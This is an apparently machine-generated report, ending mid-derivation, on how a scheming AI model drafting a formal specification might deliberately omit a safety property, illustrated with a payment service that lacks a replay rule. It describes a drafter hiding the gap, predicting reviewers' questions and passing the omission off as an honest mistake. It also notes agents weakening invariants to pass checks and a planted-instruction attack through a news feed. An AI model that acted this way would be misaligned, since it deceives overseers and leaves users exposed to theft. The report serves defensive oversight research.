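# Deliberate Omission of Safety Properties When an AI Model Drafts a Specification

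## What a specification is and what a deliberate omission looks like

A specification states precisely which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers test the system against it or prove that the system satisfies it. Each requirement is a property, such as "no balance falls below zero" for a payment service. For decades people wrote specifications by hand, and they wrote full mathematical ones only for a small class of critical software such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels. Large language models now draft specifications too.

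Deliberate omission is one way that arrangement could go wrong. Suppose a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, and someone asks it to list the properties a system must satisfy. It writes most of the list well but leaves out the one property that its planned misuse of the system would violate. No published experiment appears to have tested a model for exactly this behaviour. The reasons to take it seriously come from logic, game theory and experiments on related questions. A later section covers the evidence on whether models withhold information on purpose.

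### What a proof establishes

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, explains that specifications are appealing because people can examine them instead of the system. Its example is the Rust programming language, whose compiler guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language will produce no memory errors. The guarantee doesn't cover anything else the program might do, good or bad.

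The specification of a single function is usually a contract made up of a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which the code must guarantee when it finishes. For a withdrawal, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and no larger than the balance, and the postcondition that the new balance equals the old one minus the amount. If the precondition fails, the contract guarantees nothing. For whole systems, engineers also write invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state the system can reach.

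Formal verification means proving, with software that checks every step of the proof, that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every input the precondition allows, so it is a far stronger result than a test, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. But it establishes only the properties written in the specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of the software newsletter Computer Things, gives a minimal example. A function `inc` should add one to a number, but its specification says only that it takes an integer and returns an integer. The code subtracts one and still provably meets that specification. In the extreme case, shown in *Spec-Harness* (2026), a standard checker for Java programs accepts the postcondition "true", which every result satisfies.

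The overseer is the party whose interests the specification should protect and who decides whether to accept it. Let *W* be the set of behaviours the overseer would accept, *S* the set the specification accepts, and *B* the set of things the program can do. A proof establishes that *B* lies inside *S*, but the overseer wants *B* to lie inside *W*. The proof guarantees this only if *S* also lies inside *W*, so that the specification rejects everything the overseer would reject. Such a specification is complete. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the word in much the same way and pairs it with soundness, the requirement that a specification should not reject valid implementations. He notes that both properties are hard to judge because the only authority on whether a specification is right is the user, whose intent is in the user's head.

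Each property on the list restricts *S*, so removing one can only enlarge *S* or leave it unchanged. Any program that met five properties also meets four of them. A check of a program against its specification therefore cannot fail because a property is missing, and may become easier to pass. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* that when the program may be wrong, "verification pass is not always a success signal". A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification. If it passes, the specification may be too weak to exclude the fault.

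### Why models now draft specifications

Formal verification used to be rare because of its expense. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, an operating-system microkernel with 8,700 lines of C code, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. He expects language models to make verification less expensive, because a model can write proof attempts with little human labor and a small trusted checker rejects the bad ones, even if the model invents nonsense along the way.

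Writing the specification also took a long time. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the team's own earlier projects, a good specification of one system in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems, took months. Their new tool has coding agents do the whole job. The agents read the code, documentation and bug reports, then write both the model of the system and the invariants it must satisfy. When run on 48 open-source systems, the tool found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the real code. This practical benefit is serious enough that people will keep asking models to write specifications even if they have doubts about it.

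Lahiri argues that models produce code faster than people can review it, and that formal specifications are then the only way to check code against intent that can keep pace. The same models can also write those specifications.

Machine-checked proof shifts trust towards the specification. If a machine checks the proof, nobody needs to trust the proof's author, and if the proof covers the code, nobody needs to read the code. Kleppmann looks forward to this and compares it to the way programmers already ignore the machine code that a compiler emits. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) applies the idea in a banking case study, leaving the generated code uninspected and relying on the specification, proofs and run-time checks. A person must still judge whether the properties are the right ones and how many there should be. As Galois puts it, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."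 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats specifying and validating the desired behaviour as a separate research problem from verifying that a system meets its specification, and easier proof helps with the second problem.

Kleppmann considers that AI agents might help write specifications. He foresees subtleties getting lost in translation between ordinary and formal language, and calls this a manageable risk. That seems fair for accidental losses, but much less obviously so when the translator has an interest in what gets lost. That possibility is one reason some people want formal proofs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends them partly as a defence against models that develop misaligned objectives and work to undermine their developers and users, but grants that the defence covers only what people can formally define. If the suspect model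 also writes the definitions, it could leave out the properties that would constrain it.

### A payment service with one property missing

Consider a payment service that holds accounts and moves money between them when account holders send signed requests. Its owner needs five properties:

1. No balance falls below zero.
2. The total amount of money in all accounts stays the same.
3. Every debit matches a request signed by the account holder.
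4. The service logs every change.
5. The service executes no signed request twice.

The owner asks a model for a specification, and the draft contains properties (1) to (4), clearly worded and correct. Property (5) is absent.

Ann has 100 in her account and Ben has nothing. Ann signs one request to pay Ben 10. The service executes it, leaving Ann with 90. The service then receives and executes the same signed request nine more times. Ann now has 0 and Ben has 100.

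Every written property held throughout. After *k* runs Ann's balance was 100 − 10*k*, which never went negative, and the total was 100 at each step. Each debit matched the payer, payee and amount in a request that Ann had signed. The log has ten accurate entries. Someone who read it afterwards would see the repetition, so property (4) may help find the thief, but it does not stop the theft. An eleventh run would break property (1), so the service must refuse it, which caps Ann's loss at whatever she had in the account.

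Omitting property (5) leaves a gap that property (3) does not close. Property (3) requires every debit to have a matching signed request, but one request can match ten debits. Property (5) requires each request to lead to at most one debit. Neither property implies the other. If the drafter had worded (3) more strictly, so that every debit needed its own request, (3) would have implied (5), and omitting (5) would have left no gap.

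Farchi's case study contains a similar example. He had ChatGPT translate a description of bank transfers into Z, a mathematical notation for specifications. The draft contract named a source user and a source account but never required that the account belong to the user, so it permitted a debit from an account the user did not own. This is close to a failure of property (3) in the payment service example. Farchi also had a proof that transfers conserve the total amount of money. The proof still succeeded because money is conserved whoever owns the account, which is why, in his words, it "never exposed" the gap. He found the gap by reviewing the draft, which he could check against his original description because that included the ownership rule. Someone who starts from a vague request has no such text to check against.

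Nothing suggests that the model left the rule out on purpose. But the case shows that the example's logical structure is realistic, and that one important property can be proved while another is missing.

### What the threat requires

The threat is an exploit that satisfies every written property and violates the missing one. An exploit here means a behaviour that serves the drafter's hidden goal and that the overseer would reject. For the payment service, (1), (2), (3) and (4) all allow the tenfold payment, but (5) does not.

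For a deliberate omission to pay off, the drafter needs four things.

It must know the property. A drafter to whom repeated requests never occurred has made an ordinary mistake.

The model must know the exploit, at least in outline. It has to see that re-sending Ann's request would break (5) but leave the other four properties intact. This is not difficult for a payment system, since security engineers have a standard name for the trick, a replay attack, and a model able to write the other four properties well has very probably encountered it. In an unfamiliar system, finding an exploit that satisfies all the remaining properties could be hard.

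The drafter also needs to estimate what reviewers will miss. If a reviewer notices a missing property, the drafter loses the exploit and perhaps the overseer's trust. The estimate can be wrong, and the drafter may have little to base it on.

Finally, the drafter needs a later chance to use the gap. A payment is duplicated only if someone builds a service that accepts repeated requests and someone then repeats one. A careful programmer might add a check for duplicates without being asked, and then the gap does no harm, at least until someone rewrites the code from the specification. The drafter has a much better chance of using the gap if it also writes the program or can later send requests from inside the finished system.

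The first two are matters of capability, and it would be unwise to assume a strong model lacks them. The others depend a good deal on how the overseer arranges the work.

### Honest omissions and badly worded properties

Honest omissions, in which a property is left out through ignorance or error, are common. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote formal specifications for 500 real software issues, given only the issue description and the code repository. A panel of language models audited the specifications and passed about 56% of them on average across three verification tools. For the functions the model chose to describe, the specifications almost always rejected faulty code, failing that test in only 3.9% of cases. But in 42.5% of cases, the specification covered too few functions for the task. Whatever a specification leaves out "stays unconstrained",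 as Ma and colleagues put it, so a program can verify against it and still be wrong on the rest. The auditors' verdicts aren't proof, and the rates would differ on other tasks. Still, a model's draft quite often seems to include good properties but omit others that are needed, even when nobody suspects the model of anything.

People leave things out in the same way. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes an invented but plausible incident at a financial firm, in which an AI assistant reads a news item containing planted hostile instructions and drafts an email advising a client to wire money. The rule that would have stopped it was that text from the news feed may inform summaries but may not produce recommendations. The firm could have expressed and enforced that rule, but nobody had written it down.

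A deliberate omission can produce exactly the same document as an honest one, because the text does not record what the drafter knew. But a deliberate gap is likely to be one the drafter already knows how to exploit, while honest gaps tend to occur wherever the drafter's attention ran out, and most of those are gaps no one is waiting to exploit. For this reason, one commenter on the LessWrong post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* writes the top-level statements of mathematical proofs with as little AI help as possible, so that they are exposed only to his own, hopefully random, mistakes and not to adversarial manipulation.

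Some cases fall in between. Cheng and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for passing a particular check may weaken an invariant in order to pass. Doing so raises the agent's score at the expense of what the overseer wanted, but it requires no long-range plan or thought of a later exploit. This does not count as deliberate omission in the sense used here, though an overseer who finds a weakened specification may struggle to tell the two apart.

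A badly worded property is a different fault from a missing one, because a reader can examine its wording. Lahiri discusses a model-written specification for a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. It requires that everything in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. Changing an "if" to "if and only if" fixed this by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result. An example like the empty list is a witness, a concrete behaviour that the specification accepts and the overseer would reject. A witness proves that the specification is faulty, and the wording of the property gives a reader some idea of where to look for one. A missing property gives no such clue, and the next section discusses how much that hampers a reader who has only the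 document.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since one could describe the payment draft as having a badly worded property (3) instead of a missing property (5). Assumptions blur it further. If the draft included (5) but assumed that each request reaches the service only once, the guarantee would not cover repeated requests, which are the reason it exists. Computer Things makes a similar observation about a well-known bug in binary search, where the sum of two large numbers overflows. One can argue either that the people who proved the algorithm correct proved the wrong property or that they made a wrong assumption about integers. For an overseer, the classification matters less than whether the accepted set contains something unacceptable.

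### Drafter, implementer, reviewer

The rest of this report refers to three roles: the drafter, who writes the specification; the implementer, who builds a system to meet it; and the reviewer, who checks the specification on the overseer's behalf. A person or a model can fill any of these roles, and one model can fill several. Who fills each role matters a great deal in later sections.

The post *rewrite all the code all the time* describes a thought experiment in which a government gives every software project to two contractors who are bitter competitors. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it. The first contractor expects its rival to use every freedom the text allows, so it has a strong reason to close gaps. If the same contractor held both jobs and meant harm, it would have a reason to leave a gap open.

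Current practice is often closer to having one AI write both the specification and the program. In one of the settings that Ma and colleagues tested, the same agent wrote both. In Farchi's study, ChatGPT drafted the Z contracts, wrote the conservation proof and generated the code, and Farchi was the only reviewer.

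## What can be concluded from the specification alone

Suppose a reviewer has only the payment draft with its four properties, and no requirements document, program or second draft to compare it with. The reviewer could notice a wrong property by reading it. For example, if property (2) read "the total amount of money never rises", the reviewer might ask whether money may vanish. But nothing in the draft would prompt the reviewer to ask about repeated requests. The reviewer would have to think of them unprompted, and someone who could do that reliably for every danger would have little need for the drafter.

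A reviewer can challenge errors in a specification more easily than omissions. How much this limits the review depends on whether the reviewer examines the list of properties or the behaviours that the list allows.

### Certifying that nothing is missing

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the asymmetry in a short mathematical result. It assumes a finite set of candidates, an unknown subset that belongs, and a written list that ought to match that subset. The list's reviewer can consult a perfect judge, who correctly answers whether any single candidate belongs. But the reviewer can ask only about candidates it can name, and it has fewer questions than there are candidates off the list. It also has no certificate of coverage, an outside guarantee such as "the full set has ten members".

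Under these rules, the reviewer can easily find wrong entries by asking the judge about each entry on the list. Finding every missing entry is harder because the reviewer has too few questions to ask about every candidate, so at least one candidate off the list goes unchecked. Suppose two cases match on everything the reviewer asked about, but the unchecked candidate belongs on the list in only one of them. The judge gives the same answers in both, so the reviewer cannot tell them apart. If it declares the list complete, it is wrong in the case where the candidate belongs.

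In the payment case, the candidates are possible properties. Suppose there are 1,000, and the draft includes four. The reviewer asks about 995 of the other 996, and the judge answers "not needed" every time. The remaining property could still be "the service executes no signed request twice".

The proof is hard to dispute, so any doubt has to be about its assumptions. It assumes that the reviewer judges every candidate correctly, which favours the reviewer. A real reviewer misjudges some candidates and so would do worse.

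The limit on questions applies to every reviewer of a specification, however patient, because there is always another property to consider. Anyone can write one more sentence about a payment service, for example. The limit does not apply in a small closed space, where the reviewer can go through everything.

The result also assumes that candidate properties are unrelated, when in fact some imply others. If the judge confirms that every debit needs its own matching signed request, that one answer covers repeated payments, unsigned payments and payments of the wrong amount. By asking general questions, a reviewer can therefore check candidates much faster than the counting argument suggests. This still gives the reviewer no certificate, because knowing that a general property covers everything requires knowing that no bad behaviour satisfies it, which is the original question.

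Chen and colleagues argue that certificates are unavailable exactly where people need them, because the full set of properties is what someone is trying to write down. For specifications, this seems a little too pessimistic, because some documents can serve as partial certificates. An industry checklist for payment systems may well have an entry for repeated requests, and Farchi could compare ChatGPT's contract with a description that included the ownership rule. Such documents cover only what their writers thought of, and they are useful against a suspect drafter only if someone else wrote them. A certificate may also show that a property is missing without identifying it, as when someone knows only that there should be five.

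The result shows that, in the worst case, the candidate the reviewer didn't ask about might be the missing one, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. A reviewer who asks about the most familiar dangers first may leave only obscure ones unasked, and if the drafter is honest, the remaining risk could be quite small. But a drafter that can predict the reviewer's questions may omit a property the reviewer never asks about. Chen and colleagues claim only that nobody can certify the absence of omissions. This doesn't rule out noticing one, and the models they tested as reviewers did propose additions, though many were wrong.

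Their lists contain acceptable things, such as correct answers to a question, so leaving one off makes the check too strict, and it rejects good work. Leaving a safety property out of a specification has the opposite effect, making the check too loose, so that it accepts bad behaviour. The theorem still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on what the candidates are, but this difference gives the reviewer another way to look for the fault.

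### The missing property as an accepted behaviour

The payment draft lists too few properties, so it accepts too many behaviours. Let *S* again be the set of behaviours the specification accepts and *W* the set the overseer would accept, and let *P* be the set of behaviours that satisfy the missing property. If the overseer needs that property, every behaviour in *W* satisfies it, so *W* lies inside *P*. Any behaviour that satisfies all the written properties but breaks the missing one is in *S* but outside *P*. It is therefore also outside *W*, which makes it a witness.

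An honest omission may have no witness, meaning no behaviour that satisfies the remaining properties but breaks the missing one. This happens when the remaining properties imply the missing one, and the omission then does no harm. If the drafter omitted the property deliberately and judged its exploit correctly, the exploit is itself a witness, and the drafter can't remove it without giving up the plan.

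Completeness is a claim about every behaviour the specification accepts, so a reviewer can refute it with a single counterexample without first thinking of the missing property.

Suppose Ann has 100, Ben has nothing, and Ann has signed one request to pay Ben 10. Properties (1) to (4) allow the service to execute that request any number of times from zero to ten, so Ben can end up with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Nine of these eleven outcomes break property (5). A reviewer who listed the possible balances might well ask why Ben can end up with 20, and the answer would lead them to the missing property even if they had never heard of replay attacks.

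In one of the eleven outcomes, the service ignores Ann's request altogether, and none of the owner's five properties forbids that. A service that never pays anybody satisfies all five. So even the owner's full list of properties was incomplete, assuming the owner wants payments to go through.

Searching for a bad behaviour has a practical advantage over searching for a forgotten property. With a formal specification, tools can generate large numbers of behaviours that satisfy the written properties, and a program can often check whether a given behaviour does, but no program can check whether the drafter should have included a missing property. A bad behaviour that the specification accepts is also easy to confirm, because the reviewer only has to check it against the written properties and ask the owner whether it is acceptable.

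*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the same situation for the objectives that people give to AI agents. A designer can usually patch an objective against a particular failure once somebody has identified it, but there are far too many possible failures to list in advance. Looking at behaviours doesn't solve this problem. The accepted behaviours aren't listed individually, and there may be infinitely many, so the reviewer can't check them all. A search that finds nothing still leaves the reviewer without a certificate.

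A witness can therefore exist and do the overseer no good, for two reasons.

A witness may exist that nobody finds. The shortest witness against the payment draft is one request executed twice, which a tool will find if it tries every history of two steps. Other witnesses take longer to find. If the system can do ten different things at each step, there are 100 histories of two steps and 10^40 histories of forty steps. No tool can try 10^40 histories one at a time, so even a very large search could miss a witness that needs forty particular steps, unless the tool can rule out many histories at once.

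A reviewer may also see a bad outcome and take it for normal behaviour. The tool can't flag the outcome by itself, because the behaviour meets the specification, which is the only standard the tool has. If the tool prints "Ann 80, Ben 20", a tired reviewer sees a payment of 20. If it prints the two debits beside the single request that Ann signed, the reviewer can easily see that one request was debited twice. In a specialised system, a bad outcome might look normal to any reviewer who lacks the relevant expertise, however well the tool presents it.

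More computing power, or an opponent with a reason to search for witnesses, helps with the first of these failures but does little for the second, which depends on the judgement of whoever looks at the result.

### Unlucky gaps and chosen gaps

An accidental omission from a specification can still do serious harm if something later optimizes for that specification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this with a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about *L* features of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only *J* of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but the features compete for limited resources, so once those are fully used, the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and the robot improves its objective as far as it can.

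"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective.

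Suppose, for example, that diversity and well-being start at 6 each and revenue and engagement at about 3.7 each, and that no feature can fall below zero. Utility is then about 19.5. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. The objective is then 10 and can still increase, so the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero. By then the objective has risen to about 14.1 and utility has fallen to the same value.

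Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this result extends beyond the example. If the process converges, every feature that the objective omits ends at its lowest value. If such a feature were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a feature that the objective includes. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation will eventually push the person's utility down to any given level or below, whichever features the objective mentions, provided that an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every utility level, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Given some technical assumptions, it is enough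 that returns diminish towards zero, so that each further unit of resources spent on a feature does less good than the one before.

The condition that everything competes for resources is strong, but it is often close to true in software. Checking for duplicate requests takes storage and time. A team that tunes the payment service for speed, subject only to properties (1) to (4), has a reason to drop the check. Nobody meant to harm Ann, but the drafter forgot a property that happened to slow the service down.

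In the model, a human rather than the robot chooses which features to mention, whereas a scheming drafter itself chooses which property to omit so that it can use the gap. It doesn't need long optimisation to do damage, because it already has a particular exploit in mind. So the theorem does not describe deliberate omission, though it shows that an overseer has reason to worry about gaps even with an honest drafter.

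The model's remedies also transfer badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do well by revising the objective at short intervals, each time mentioning the features that matter most at that moment. They assume that the person can see the state of the world, that the robot changes it slowly compared with the revisions, and that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned feature only as far as it must to raise a mentioned one. Without efficiency, the robot might destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain, and the best policy that guarantees anything is to switch it off at once. An exploit is closer to this case, because the thief who repeats Ann's request takes her money without improving anything the owner asked for.

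In a later and more demanding result of the same kind, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The bound is a product of two factors. The first grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the objective has to identify, since any one of them may be unreachable. They suggest that this number could be in the millions or billions for an agent that maintains a company's software. The theorem assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. This is a severe simplification, although a second version allows the agent to generalise within groups of similar outcomes.

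Near the start, they assume that the stated objective is statistically independent of the environment, given the designer's true preferences. Mistakes in the objective are then unrelated to which actions happen to be possible, which precisely defines an unlucky gap. This assumption is the most revealing part for deliberate omission, because a drafter breaks it by leaving out property (5) in the expectation that the finished service will accept repeated requests.

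Marklund and colleagues find that limiting an agent's capabilities can keep a flawed objective safe and even useful, because finding the catastrophic outcomes takes great competence. When a gap in the specification is deliberate, whoever chose it has already found a harmful outcome it allows. Carrying out an exploit as simple as sending a request again takes very little competence, so limiting the agent that runs the finished system would probably help much less.

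### Positive specifications

One remedy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggests a way to write specifications. If the robot must keep every feature that its objective doesn't mention exactly as it was, then any gain in the objective is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to enforce in the world at large. It is often feasible in a program, because a specification can list the data that an operation may change and require everything else to stay the same.

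A positive specification states what the system must do and forbids everything else. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala (2026) argues that such specifications block whole classes of attack that their writers never thought about. He is mainly concerned with attacks in which an outsider gets a system to run the outsider's own code. There are many such attacks, and new ones keep appearing, so a specification that had to forbid each one by name would never be finished.

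Chlipala argues by contradiction. Suppose a specification forbids at least one behaviour that a program could produce, and someone has proved that the system meets it. If the system had a flaw that let an attacker run arbitrary code, the attacker could produce the forbidden behaviour. That would contradict the proof, so the flaw can't exist. Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that requires only that every output be positive. Even this very weak requirement is enough to rule out the flaw, because an attacker who controlled the service could make it return zero.

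The proof rules out any flaw that would let an attacker take over the system, even one who would then avoid breaking the specification, because it covers everything an attacker could do with the flaw. The argument requires the proof to cover the system as it actually runs. If the proof concerns an idealised program, an attacker could get in through the hardware or software beneath it without contradicting the proof.

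The argument doesn't require a positive specification. The payment draft without property (5) also rules out some behaviours, such as negative balances, so if someone proved that the service satisfies properties (1) to (4), nobody could take it over completely. A drafter that omits one property is therefore limited to exploits that satisfy all the others.

Chlipala's argument does not apply to those exploits, and the tenfold payment is one of them. This exploit needs no injected code because the service makes ten payments, all of which the specification allows.

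Chlipala imagines a very similar case, a shopping agent with a bug that makes it place the last order over and over. He argues that the bug would violate a range of specifications, from "only place orders that the user explicitly OKs" to a rule against exceeding the user's credit card limit, because the repeated order might be a huge one. That is true of an agent that repeats orders without checking the limit, but an agent that checks before each repetition never exceeds it, just as the payment service never takes Ann below zero. The rule about explicit approval has the same weakness as property (3) if one approval can cover ten orders. A general specification rules out the bug only if it makes clear how many orders each approval allows.

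Sometimes the specification leaves out a whole dimension of the system's behaviour. Chlipala briefly acknowledges that people overlook such dimensions, and gives the example of secrets leaking through timing. Suppose the payment service takes slightly longer to refuse a request when Ann's account could almost have covered it. Someone who sends requests and measures the delays might learn roughly how much money Ann has. If the specification describes only requests, replies and balances, a fast refusal and a slow one count as the same behaviour, so no property written in those terms can distinguish them.

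This also limits the search for witnesses. A tool that generates behaviours without times will never produce one that exposes the leak. Even with times included, a single run may look harmless, because the leak appears only when someone compares two runs that differ in Ann's balance. The LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes a similar limit. A proof rules out attacks that depend on a mismatch between the program and its specification, but attacks remain possible where the specification fails to match the world and through side channels such as timing. The post therefore treats formal verification as one of several layers of defence.

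### The payment service rewritten

Within the dimensions it does cover, a positive specification changes what a drafter has to do in order to leave a gap. The owner of the payment service could ask for a rule in place of a list of prohibitions:

*Apply each distinct signed request once if the payer's balance covers it, and change no balance in any other way.*

In Ann's case, this rule allows only one of the eleven outcomes, in which she ends with 90 and Ben with 10. It excludes the repeated payments and the service that ignores her. Properties (1), (2), (3) and (5) follow from the rule if no balance starts below zero and applying a request means moving the stated amount from payer to payee.

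A drafter that wants to allow repeated payments can no longer do so by leaving out a rule. If it writes no rule for signed requests, the service is not permitted to move any money and is useless. It has to write a wrong rule, such as "apply each signed request received if the payer's balance covers it". A reviewer who checks what happens when the service receives the same request twice can then see from the text that it pays twice, provided the balance covers both payments.

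This makes the fault easier to find than if there were no wording to examine. A hurried reviewer could still miss it, because "each signed request received" sounds natural and the difference in wording is small.

The word "distinct" also needs a definition, and people would quickly notice an honest mistake in it. If the specification treats two requests as the same whenever the payer, payee and amount match, and Ann pays Ben 10 on Monday, the service will refuse when she tries to pay him another 10 on Friday. She would complain, and someone would add an identifying number for each request to the definition.

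### Allow-lists and refusals

An allow-list names the permitted actions, and the system refuses all others. Omissions from it tend to get noticed. If the drafter forgets a permission, the first person who needs it is refused, and that person has a concrete case and usually a reason to report it. A missing entry on a list of forbidden actions is more likely to go unreported, because the system carries out the action and the only person sure to notice may be the one who profits from it.

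The invented financial firm in Kumar and Jha's paper had no rule to stop text from a news feed from producing recommendations to clients. If the firm had instead listed the sources that may produce recommendations and left the news feed off, the assistant's email would never have gone out, even if nobody at the firm had imagined an attack through the news. The firm could still have listed the feed by mistake, but a reviewer could have challenged that entry.

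Chen and colleagues describe omissions from a set of acceptable answers as silent. This also applies to an allow-list, which is a set of acceptable actions, and it is compatible with the list's omissions being noticed in use. An omission is silent for someone who reads the list, but it comes to light when someone submits a good item and sees the system reject it. In an automated pipeline there may be nobody to object, and a wrongly rejected answer just counts as wrong. A refusal is informative only if it reaches a person who knows that the action was legitimate and can get the list changed.

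With an allow-list, a drafter that wants room for its exploit must add a permission or word one too broadly, rather than leave out a prohibition. An entry such as "carry out account maintenance" could cover almost anything, so the protection depends on entries being narrow enough to judge. An allow-list may also become loose without any scheming, because refusals annoy people and the easiest way to stop the complaints is to broaden an entry.

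The approach gets harder as the system is given more freedom. Describing everything a payment service should do is feasible, but Chlipala himself expects that people would give a superintelligent system so much latitude that no concise specification could capture what it should do. Overseers of such a system would probably have to fall back at least partly on prohibitions.

Refusals expose missing permissions but not missing duties. Property (4) requires the service to log every change, and the positive rule for payments doesn't mention a log. If the specification also forbids changes to any other stored data, a programmer who adds logging will see the program fail verification and ask why. But a programmer who doesn't think of logging will write a service that passes verification and handles every payment correctly without keeping a record. No customer will be refused because the log is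 missing.

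## What game theory says about an informed drafter's silence

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers instead of drafters. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's total lifetime cost. Even if the chart is accurate, the customer should ask why the salesman chose it and whether he has others he didn't show.

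In a disclosure game, a sender knows something that a receiver would like to know. The sender can reveal all, part or none of it, but cannot falsify it, because anything it reveals comes with proof. The receiver then makes a decision, which the sender wants to be as favourable to itself as possible, whatever the truth is.

An overseer can turn the review of a specification into such a game. Suppose the owner of the payment service asks the drafter to show that the specification forbids executing a signed request twice. If it does, the drafter can derive the prohibition from the written properties, and software can check the derivation. Otherwise, no valid derivation exists, and the drafter can only decline or change the subject. The conclusion the owner should draw from a refusal depends on how much the drafter knows. It also matters whether the owner thinks to ask.

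### Why silence should reveal bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a sender in this position ends up revealing almost everything. This argument is usually called unravelling. Suppose a sender draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and may either show it to a receiver or say nothing. The receiver tries to guess the number accurately, and the sender earns more the higher the guess.

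If every sender kept quiet, the receiver's best guess would be the average, 3. A sender who holds a 5 does better by showing it. The receiver can therefore infer from silence that the number is at most 4, and the best guess falls to 2.5. Now a sender with a 4 does better by showing it, and the guess after silence falls to 2. Senders with a 3 then show theirs, the guess falls to 1.5, and senders with a 2 do the same. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to show it, so the receiver should guess 1 whenever the sender is silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the same argument with firms, where the one with the best news discloses first, then the one with the second-best, and so on.

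*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) proves a version in which the seller of a good may also be vague, for instance by certifying only that its quality lies between 2 and 5. A buyer who has followed the argument treats the quality as 2. The proof requires that the seller can prove the exact quality and that the buyer is cautious, meaning the buyer gives some weight to every possibility that nobody has yet ruled out. A buyer who is rational but not cautious could believe that a vague seller has the best quality in the range, and sellers of poor goods could then stay vague.

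A cautious owner of the payment service assumes that the specification permits every danger the owner names until the drafter proves otherwise. A drafter with nothing to hide only has the extra work of writing the proofs, and a general assurance that the service handles requests safely is no longer enough to conceal a gap.

The argument also assumes that the sender knows what the receiver wants to hear. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post is mainly about a sender who doesn't know this and may be safest staying silent. An honest drafter can easily be in that position. If it doesn't know whether the owner wants a daily limit on payments, it may leave the limit out rather than impose one nobody asked for.

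### When the sender may not know

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any information. A sender with no information cannot prove that it has none, so a sender with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

Suppose again that the numbers run from 1 to 5, but the sender learns the number only half the time, and an informed sender shows a 3, 4 or 5 and hides a 1 or 2. In a typical run of 100 rounds, 50 senders are silent because they don't know their number, and those numbers average 3. Another 10 are silent because they have a 1, and 10 because they have a 2. The average over these 70 silent rounds is 180/70, or about 2.6, so that is the receiver's best guess when the sender is silent. An informed sender with a 1 or 2 therefore does better by staying silent, and one with a 3, 4 or 5 does better by showing the number.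 Neither the sender nor the receiver has a reason to change strategy, so the 1s and 2s stay hidden.

If the sender learns the number nine times in ten, the receiver's best guess after silence falls to about 1.7, so a sender with a 2 prefers to show it and only the 1s stay hidden. The sender can hide less bad news as the receiver becomes surer that the sender is informed. *Hiding a Flaw* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) mentions two earlier laboratory studies with possibly uninformed senders and reports that their results broadly agreed with the theory.

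A drafter that left out property (5) on purpose can likewise pass the omission off as an honest mistake, because honest drafters forget things too. An overseer can rule out one innocent explanation by establishing what the drafter knows. If the same model, asked in a separate conversation about attacks on payment systems, describes repeated requests in detail, then it did not omit the property out of ignorance. It might still have forgotten it while writing.

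### The probability that the drafter is hostile

Suppose an overseer finds that a draft lacks a property the system needs, and wants to know how likely the drafter is to have left it out on purpose. Let *s* be the probability, before anyone looks at the draft, that the drafter is hostile. Let *h* be the probability that an honest drafter would omit this property. Assume for now that a hostile drafter always omits it.

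Take 10,000 drafts and let *s* be 1%. Hostile drafters wrote 100 of them, and all 100 lack the property. Honest drafters wrote the other 9,900, of which 9,900 × *h* lack it. The share of deficient drafts that come from hostile drafters is therefore 100 / (100 + 9,900*h*). In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(hostile, given the omission) = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*).

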